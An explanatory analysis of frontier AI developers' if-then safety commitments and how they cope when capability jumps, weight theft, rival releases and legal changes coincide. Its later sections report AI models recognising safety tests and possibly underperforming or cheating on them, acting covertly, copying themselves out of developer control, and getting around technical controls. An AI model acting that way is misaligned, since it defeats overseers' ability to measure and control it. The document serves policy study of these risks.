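# Can if-then safety commitments handle several uncertainties resolving at once?

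## What is an if-then safety commitment, and what does it mean for uncertainties to resolve at once?

An if-then safety commitment is a promise about artificial intelligence (AI) that takes effect when a stated condition comes true. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must put certain protections in place before continuing work on it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing these promises in 2023 in safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risk from their own models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were the earliest. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

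The basic form of an if-then commitment deals with one condition, but several uncertainties can resolve at once. A company could discover that its model has crossed a danger threshold in the same month that hackers enter its network, a competitor releases a stronger model and a government changes the rules. Whether the commitment still works then depends on how its parts fit together, so it helps to follow a single commitment from start to finish.

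### One commitment in detail

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky worked through an example for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute. He had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

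His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and even fewer also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it. The commitment sets out what must happen if such a model appears.

The commitment starts with a trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky adds in his notes that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. A trigger defined by what a model can do is called a capability threshold.

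Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines are good policy, but they shared a concern that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, for instance as a benchmark score, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. One former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

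The next step is to test whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would give determined novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they managed to release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers can instead set volunteers a laboratory task involving a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to learn which steps novices find hardest. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often gave the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy set of questions is probably far from the trigger, but passing doesn't show how close it is.

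A second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could settle the matter further, and the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability. Even a good test can mislead, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

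The "then" part of this commitment has two safeguards. The company may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the weapons advice from it. It may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Stealing the weights defeats the deployment safeguard no matter how well the company built it, because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

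The last part is the fallback: if the company cannot provide these protections, it should not deploy or even store a model with the trigger ability until it can. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs. Without a fallback, the commitment doesn't specify what a developer must do if it misses its own deadline.

### Why advocates wanted it, and what critics said

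Part of the commitment's appeal was that it costs the developer little beyond testing unless the tests indicate danger. It also had political appeal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the general design, was an attempt to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because they disagree only about whether its "if" condition will be met.

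If-then commitments also gave engineers a target. A company that expects to have a model capable of advising on weapons in a given number of years can work backwards to the security staff it must hire and the defences it must build. When Anthropic announced its policy, it argued that the prospect of a pause would give it a direct reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow further training.

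*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, objects bluntly that such policies presume a frontier model is safe until proven otherwise, leave each company to choose how much risk to accept, and let it break its promises if it worries about competitors. The point about competitors is accurate. METR had in effect recommended a competitor clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what rivals do. A developer that believes others are creating unacceptable risk, and that has exhausted other ways of preventing it, may in some scenarios continue its work. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that this work is no longer safe. METR wanted to avoid careful companies slowing down while careless ones do not, and it also wrote that voluntary promises would not be enough. The objection about presuming safety is harder to settle, because much depends on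 how early the tests detect danger.

### From the first policy to the Carnegie papers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that training could continue during an evaluation.

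The policy also specified what Anthropic would do if a test triggered before the required protections were in place. It would pause training and check whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic would build better tests. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

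The label "if-then" appeared in print the next month. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major companies to lay out if-then commitments promptly, in detail and under independent scrutiny, to cover the period until regulation was complete.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It scored models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. With protections in place, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and would keep developing it only if it scored "high" or below. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger the commitments.

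Governments then spread if-then commitments more widely. Sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on 21 May. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

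When Karnofsky's first Carnegie paper came out in September 2024, if-then commitments were a year old and had almost never been tested under pressure. Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned against assuming that the commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He expected voluntary commitments to fail when they conflicted with large commercial opportunities, unless they were backed by regulation and probably international coordination. He thought it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model had a capability that should trigger a commitment. He also considered if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and acknowledged that people might be watching for the wrong risks.

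His warning about speed applies most directly to simultaneous events, because fast progress leaves less time between decisions. But he also pointed out that some safeguards, especially strong security for model weights, would help against many threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Karnofsky's second paper, published in December 2024, offered six candidate triggers:

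- advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon;
- strengthening a state's chemical or biological weapons programme;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective;
- strengthening a state's cyber operations;
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws;
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. All six describe what a model can do, which was the paper's stated subject, but a developer's situation can change in other ways too.

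| Kind of uncertainty | The open question | An answer that calls for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the developer's own model do? | Tests show that a model can advise a novice on weapons, or can no longer rule it out |
| Security | Can outsiders, insiders or the model itself get past the developer's protections? | Someone copies the model's weights |
| Rivals | What are other developers building, and how carefully? | A competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
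| Law and government | What will the state require, forbid or press for? | A regulator orders a halt, or a ministry demands access |

An uncertainty resolves when the developer gets an answer it has to act on, even an inconclusive one. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In practice, resolution often means that the evidence has changed enough that the developer needs to justify carrying on as before.

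Two or more of these changes form a joint event if the later one arrives before the developer has finished responding to the earlier one. Suppose a test result triggers a commitment in March and the required security work takes until December. A theft in June and a new statute in October would both be part of the same joint event. The length of the response therefore matters as much as the timing of the changes, and under Anthropic's 2023 procedure a response could include defining an entire safety level and then building its protections.

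### By chance, by common cause, or in a chain

Sometimes the overlap is a coincidence. For example, a developer might find that its newest model meets the weapons-adviser trigger in the same week that a court strikes down, on grounds unrelated to AI, the statute under which the company shares test results with its government. Neither event made the other more likely, but the company would now need official advice on the model and have no legal channel for getting it.

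Other joint events have a common cause, one development that makes several changes likely together. Suppose researchers publish a training method that makes every company's models much better at long scientific tasks. Within two months, the developer's model crosses its threshold, two competitors announce models of similar strength, and a legislature opens emergency hearings. OpenAI acknowledged a narrower version of this in 2023, writing that its risk categories were "not necessarily independent" and were likely to interact.

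In a chain, one event causes the next. Suppose a model becomes very good at finding software flaws, and criminals misuse it to break into the developer's network and copy the weights. A reckless firm then buys the copy and builds on it, and the government responds by ordering the developer to suspend its service. The individual links are plausible. OpenAI named its own infrastructure among the possible targets when it explained the danger of the top level of cyber ability. Karnofsky observed that people willing to steal weights and run them with few precautions could gain an advantage in a race.

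The distinction affects what a developer can do. Good security early in a chain of events can prevent everything that follows. It can't stop rivals from adopting a published training method, though it may limit the damage. When events coincide purely by accident, a company can do little except keep some people and money in reserve. Real episodes can mix these cases, as when a common cause starts two chains.

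### What it takes to cope

A framework copes with a joint event if it still yields an action that is definite, feasible and protective.

An action is definite if two informed readers of the framework, given the facts known that day, would agree that the company must take it. A clause saying that leaders "will consider appropriate measures" does not specify a definite action, and neither do two clauses that require conflicting actions with no rule for choosing between them. An action is feasible if the company can carry it out with the staff, time, money and legal permission it has during the event, when every other demand is also pressing. It is protective if it lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with what the company would otherwise have done, given everything else that has just happened.

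An action can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the developer that made the weapons-adviser commitment learns within the same two weeks that its model meets the trigger and that a thief has a copy of the weights. The fallback is to stop deploying and storing the model, which is definite and which the company can do in an afternoon. This would cut off users who might misuse the official version, but the thief's copy would keep working. By deleting its own copy, the company could also lose its best means of finding out what the thief can now do.

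METR's competitor clause has a different weakness. If a rival pulls ahead while the developer's safeguards are unfinished, continuing is feasible. But under the clause, a developer only "may" continue "in some scenarios", so two careful readers could disagree about whether this is one of them. Whether continuing would lower the overall risk also depends on how the developer uses the competitive position it keeps.

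## Do today's frameworks depend on a single capability trigger?

Today's frameworks don't depend entirely on a single capability trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish several capability thresholds, along with rules about rivals, security and the law, so more than one kind of change can call for a response. But they wrote most of these rules to handle one change at a time, without accounting for other changes during the response.

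Developers revise these documents often, so the version matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in less than five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older than either, and the company's practices have moved beyond it. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, which Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported as a rewrite. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No successor to the 2025 text seems to have appeared by early December.

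OpenAI said in that text that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the top capability level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's Astra model reached that level in September 2026, before the update.

### The capability ladders

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

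In cybersecurity, for example, a High model might automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model might, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them.

At the High level, OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified what would be good enough at that level, it must halt further development. This halt is OpenAI's version of the fallback in Karnofsky's weapons-adviser example.

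The halt is definite, but the judgements around it are less so. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That seems right for High models, since two informed readers could easily disagree about whether a company has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

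OpenAI's self-improvement ladder shows that it can take months just to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. That faster pace would have to hold for several months to count, and other things could happen in that time.

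Anthropic sets out its ladder as a table with three columns. The first lists four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce expertise that someone would need to develop new ones;
- having enough access and autonomy, in a high-stakes setting, to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely;
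- automating or dramatically accelerating research in important fields, which for now means AI research.

The second column lists Anthropic's own plans, and the third lists its recommendations for all frontier developers. For novel weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about level four security on the five-level scale that RAND, a research institute, devised for protecting model weights.

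Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The gap between the two columns varies, though. For sabotage and known weapons, the company expects to keep meeting its own recommendations but does not guarantee it.

It has also stopped attaching a fixed list of controls to each future threshold because it found such lists "overly rigid". A developer must instead make a strong argument that its system is safe. This allows for protections that nobody has invented yet, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company has done what the threshold requires.

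Anthropic's strictest promises about competitors depend on the automated research threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration looks likely. For example, if earlier progress amounted to a ninefold gain each year, double the rate would be an 81-fold gain each year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

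Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" below some of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, explains that when a model reaches a tracked level, DeepMind responds with proportionate assessment and mitigation before the risk becomes critical. DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. According to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' published terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before any broad deployment. The tracked levels are the most useful of these changes for handling joint events, because a company that starts work earlier is more likely to finish before the next event.

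METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, including Meta's and xAI's, and identifies components that recur across them. Capability thresholds come first. The others include thorough testing, a timetable for tests, oversight, procedures for updating the policy, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the protections are ready. All of these concern a developer's own models and how it manages them, which supports the "single trigger" description. However, METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

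### When something other than capability changes

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It covers incidents and legal changes in more detail than the Preparedness Framework does. The table below combines the two.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Maintains or extends its protections and publishes its analysis of the risk; has further plans for automated research | At High, deploys only with sufficient safeguards; at Critical, halts development until it has specified adequate ones |
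| Someone breaches security or steals model weights | Commits to preventive measures, with no set procedure for the aftermath of a theft | Investigates and contains the incident under separate response plans |
| A rival releases a comparable model | May have to delay, may have to improve a safeguard, or may have no new duty | May adjust its own requirements in that capability area, under four conditions |
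| The law changes | Deals with legal requirements in separate documents | Reviews its governance framework at least once a year, with legal changes among the factors |
| Two of these happen together | Makes some duties depend on both capability and rivals; links recommended security to regulation | Considers rivals' models when judging its own safeguards |

Anthropic's policy treats model theft as something to prevent, though the company may well have plans elsewhere for responding to it. Under the policy, Anthropic would presumably have to discuss a theft in its next Risk Report, an assessment of its models and safeguards that it publishes every three to six months.

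OpenAI is more specific, with separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. In a safety incident, its teams determine the cause and scope, contain the damage, and check whether they must notify the authorities. A breach can also trigger a review under the capability rules. OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to check any reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, and to review whether they are still sufficient. A stolen model would surely count as such evidence. But the framework doesn't specify what happens during the review to a High model that is already on sale.

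Both companies keep most legal matters out of their main safety frameworks. This lets them set standards that go beyond the law and avoid rewriting a safety policy whenever a statute changes. But anyone who wants to know what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold at the same time as a new law takes effect has to read two documents and work out how they fit together.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

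The clause covers the possibility that another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This could significantly raise the risk of severe harm and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI "could" then adjust the safeguards it requires, but it does not have to. Any adjustment applies only "in that capability area", so a rival's poorly safeguarded cybersecurity model would not justify weaker protections against biological weapons.

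Four conditions apply:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the scenario has occurred.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Together, these are serious constraints. Neither a rumour about a rival nor commercial pressure would be enough. Because OpenAI has to make the change public, outsiders would also have a chance to object.

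The conditions work best when there is one rival and its safeguards are easy to observe. If two competitors released dangerous models a month apart, one with weak safeguards and the other with almost none, OpenAI could try to justify its new requirements by comparison with either, because the clause has no rule for choosing between them. The clause also may not cover theft. Criminals who released a stolen copy of OpenAI's model would raise the risk in the world just as a careless company would, but it's doubtful that they would count as "another frontier AI model developer".

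OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and no special conditions apply. It considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. OpenAI doesn't explain how this fits with the competitor clause. On a strict reading, the group uses this information only to understand the threat, but a looser reading would let it conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a similar model is already available, without anyone having to announce an adjustment.

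### Anthropic's three scenarios

By contrast, an appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three scenarios in which the state of the competition creates a duty. Two of them require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold.

In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.

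Another scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will have one soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its own work until it does.

The remaining scenario is about individual safeguards and applies to less capable models too. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

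Many situations fall outside the two scenarios that can require a delay, as a few examples show.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has a highly capable model, and it can't yet make a strong safety argument | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker | Yes, until it matches them |
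| One rival with such a model is careful and another is careless | No |
| Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, or how good their safeguards are | No |
| Anthropic's model crosses a weapons threshold but not the automated research threshold | No |
| Anthropic is ahead, and then a careless group steals its model | Unclear |

The third row follows from the word "all". A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty to delay that would apply if every competitor were careful. This is deliberate, since Anthropic wants to avoid stopping while a reckless company carries on. But it means the policy contains no such duty in the situation that people worried about an AI race fear most.

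The case in the fourth row may be the most common. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Competitors rarely announce how close they are to a breakthrough, and a sudden jump in capability across the industry would make old estimates useless.

In the last row, a theft could end Anthropic's duty to delay a model. Suppose Anthropic is delaying a highly capable model because it has a clear lead and can't yet show that the model is safe. Thieves then copy the weights and give them to an unscrupulous firm. Anthropic might reasonably conclude that it has lost its lead and no longer has to wait. Whether the firm counts as a competitor that has "developed" such a model is open to argument, but the policy has no separate provision for a lead lost through theft.

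"No" in the table means only that the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay in those scenarios. The company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Its decision might well be a good one, but an outsider couldn't predict it from the policy, so these cases fail the standard of definiteness.

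### How Anthropic can justify going ahead

Anthropic has set out a procedure for arguing that it should continue when the industry is already dangerous. The argument is based on marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already impose.

The procedure applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and bases its decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk. The Risk Report must then also describe how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must explain any benefits of continuing, and report what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage appropriate regulation. Separately, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

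Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, give the report final approval and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that can choose some of the directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. This is a check on executives, who might be tempted to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse.

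Approval could also be slow, because it applies to a Risk Report, and these come out every three to six months. Anthropic may start using a new model internally between reports, but in the next one it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given noteworthy new information. The policy doesn't define "a major role" either.

Anthropic has a faster procedure, but only changes in its own models trigger it. The company must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The "single trigger" description is accurate here, because a competitor's release, a theft or a new law doesn't require an extra analysis, although any of the three could quickly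 overturn a marginal-risk argument.

### Where the frameworks connect two changes

A few passages do deal with combinations, including some pairs of capabilities in OpenAI's framework. If a model is High or Critical in any area and can also carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself causes the harm. OpenAI also warns that a model with this kind of autonomy and High cybersecurity skills might get around technical controls, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. These rules are sensible, but each covers two capabilities of the same model.

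Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone, go further by linking security to regulation. How well a developer must protect a highly capable model depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies all bound by such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A new treaty could therefore lower the security that a threshold calls for, and the collapse of one could raise it. No other passage in these frameworks links the kinds of change so closely.

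OpenAI's yearly review of its governance framework brings together even more factors, which may include changes in law, advances in capability and incidents at other companies. The reviewers could notice a pattern that separate teams would miss, but their task is to decide whether the document needs updating, not to direct the response to an emergency.

In 2026, a security incident and the first evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other. OpenAI discussed them together and concluded that it needed "a broader approach" that extended beyond its main framework, the Preparedness Framework.

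Today's frameworks have more than one trigger, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on both capability and competition. Still, a capability nearly always triggers the strongest duties. A second change often weakens those duties. OpenAI may relax its requirements after a rival's release, and Anthropic may stop waiting once it loses its lead. If a rival released a poorly safeguarded model in the same week that thieves broke into OpenAI, OpenAI could consider weaker safeguards under one provision but would have to re-examine its safeguards under another. Its framework has no rule for which should come first.

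## Why can rules that work one at a time fail together?

OpenAI's missing order of priority is an example of a problem that software engineers know well, in which parts that work when tested alone fail in combination. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the standard example of a telephone line with call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works well by itself, but when a call arrives on a busy line, both activate, and neither design specifies which one should handle the call.

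Engineers can try the two features together on a test line. A safety framework is harder to test because its parts are promises about situations that mostly haven't occurred yet. These promises can fail together in at least six ways: gaps, conflicts, shared resources, damaged evidence, overshoot and order.

### Gaps and conflicts

If each of the four kinds of change (a capability jump, a security breach, a rival's move, and a change in law or government pressure) either happens or doesn't, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. A framework with one rule per event describes five of them, the one where nothing has happened and the four where only one event has. In the other eleven, two or more events have happened (six pairs, four triples, and one state with all four).

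A combination of events that no rule describes is a gap only if it calls for an action that none of the separate rules includes. If a model crosses a cybersecurity threshold in the month that a new law shortens the deadline for reporting incidents, the company can follow both rules. But suppose one rule requires a developer to improve a model's refusals if it can advise on weapons, and another requires the developer to hunt down intruders after a breach. If thieves take the weapons-capable model, someone should probably also tell the health ministry what that model can do, so that laboratories and hospitals can prepare, but neither rule requires this.

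Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found similar gaps at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose triggers were clear but "siloed by hazard category". For example, Mengesha found no explicit trigger or response for a cyberattack that spreads until it compromises a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. Mengesha also found none for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous the situation is. Part of this analysis concerns Anthropic's older system of safety levels, but the company's current policy has no set procedure for the aftermath of a theft either.

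A general rule for "two events at once" would not fill these gaps very well. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty, since a machine with *n* parts, each either working or broken, has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. Lagos and Ávila point out in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) that two machines with the same number of broken parts can have very different useful life left, depending on which parts broke. Likewise, a breach plus a new reporting law is mainly a problem for lawyers and security staff, while a breach plus a capability jump could be a public emergency.

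Rules that cover the same situation can still conflict. The mildest conflict is between a duty and a permission. One rule requires a developer to delay a model until its safeguards are ready, and another permits weaker safeguards because a rival has released a similar model. The developer can comply with both by waiting, since it doesn't have to use the permission. But the permission exists to lift the duty, and an executive who wants to release the model will cite it. Mengesha credits such competitor clauses with being conditional and transparent, but observes that they relax a developer's commitments without improving the response.

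Two duties can also contradict each other. Under Karnofsky's fallback, a company would delete the weights after a theft, even though its investigators need to study them.

### Shared resources and damaged evidence

Rules that never contradict each other can still require the same people. Suppose a developer has ten staff qualified to review safeguards. Responding to a capability trigger takes six of them four weeks, and so does responding to a breach. The developer can manage either response alone, but both together need twelve reviewers. Even if the developer could divide the work perfectly, 48 person-weeks would take ten people nearly five weeks. If each job needs its full team of six, the developer must do them one after the other, which takes eight weeks. A 30-day deadline, like the one Anthropic set for its extra risk analyses, would pass two days into the second job.

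A single event could occupy a small company's entire staff, leaving nobody for a second emergency. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director mentions firms that have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees (Painter, 2025). Someone told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean moving an entire 30-person team from research to security. Large developers have more staff, but they also depend on outside specialists. If one research advance pushed several companies past their thresholds in the same month, they would probably all want the same few biosecurity testers.

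Damaged evidence is harder to notice than a shortage of people. A capability trigger works only if the developer can trust its tests, and another event may have undermined them. Suppose intruders spend a month inside the servers that hold a company's biology test questions and results. If a new model then scores just below the trigger, the score may be accurate, or the intruders may have altered it. If they published the questions, later models could learn the answers from the internet, score too high, and set off false alarms.

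A more capable model can damage the evidence even without an intruder. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 records came from safety tests and benchmarks and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would identify the test record about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so later models are likely to be better. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform or cheat, and either would spoil the result.

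It is less clear whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which a model acted covertly more often when its reasoning about its situation was suppressed, and less often when the experimenters introduced the thought that it was in a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. A trigger can stop working before anyone settles this question. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, so a framework that depended on that assessment would have had no result to act on.

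### Overshoot and order

Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross two thresholds between tests. Staff who expected to start on the first set of safeguards then find that they also need the second, and may have needed it for weeks.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a limited safety margin against this. In the worst case the policy allowed for, a model falls just below the trigger, set at one-sixth of the dangerous level, and has four times as much effective compute by the next test. That puts it at four-sixths of the dangerous level, which is still safe. But if a new training method has also doubled the model's effective compute without anyone noticing, the model is at eight-sixths, one-third above the dangerous level, by the time the developer finds out.

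Slow confirmation has a similar effect. If OpenAI took three months to confirm the fivefold pace specified in its self-improvement threshold, it would by then have made progress that would take fifteen months at the 2024 rate. That could easily carry a model past a cybersecurity or biology threshold too.

Finally, the right response may depend on which event came first. Kästner and colleagues describe two add-ons for a blogging program, one that turns a code into a weather report and another that turns a colon and bracket into a smiley face. Because the weather code ends in a colon and bracket, running the smiley add-on first mangles the code by turning its ending into a face.

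Suppose a company has suffered a theft and its model has crossed the weapons threshold. If the theft came first, the thieves have an older and fairly harmless copy, and the company should fix its security before it trains anything further. If the threshold came first, the thieves have the dangerous model, and the company should call the authorities immediately. A list of sixteen states has only one entry for both cases. If order always mattered, the list would need 65 entries: one for no events, four for one event, 12 for two in sequence, 24 for three and 24 for four. The company may not even know the order, because a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold but not when.

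### How likely is a joint event?

Suppose that each of the four events has a 10 percent chance of happening in any quarter. This figure and the others in the example are illustrative, not estimates. If the events are independent, the calculation is short:

- The chance that nothing happens is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 65.6 percent.
- The chance of exactly one event is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 29.2 percent.
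- The chance of two or more is whatever remains, which is 5.2 percent.
- The chance of all four is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 0.01 percent. That is one quarter in 10,000, or about once in 2,500 years.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants don't usually assume that components fail independently. *Estimators for the binomial failure rate common cause model* describes Vesely's model, in which random shocks strike a system and every component has the same chance of failing in a given shock. Components can also fail on their own between shocks. Lagos and Ávila list the model among the established models of common-cause failure in safety assessment.

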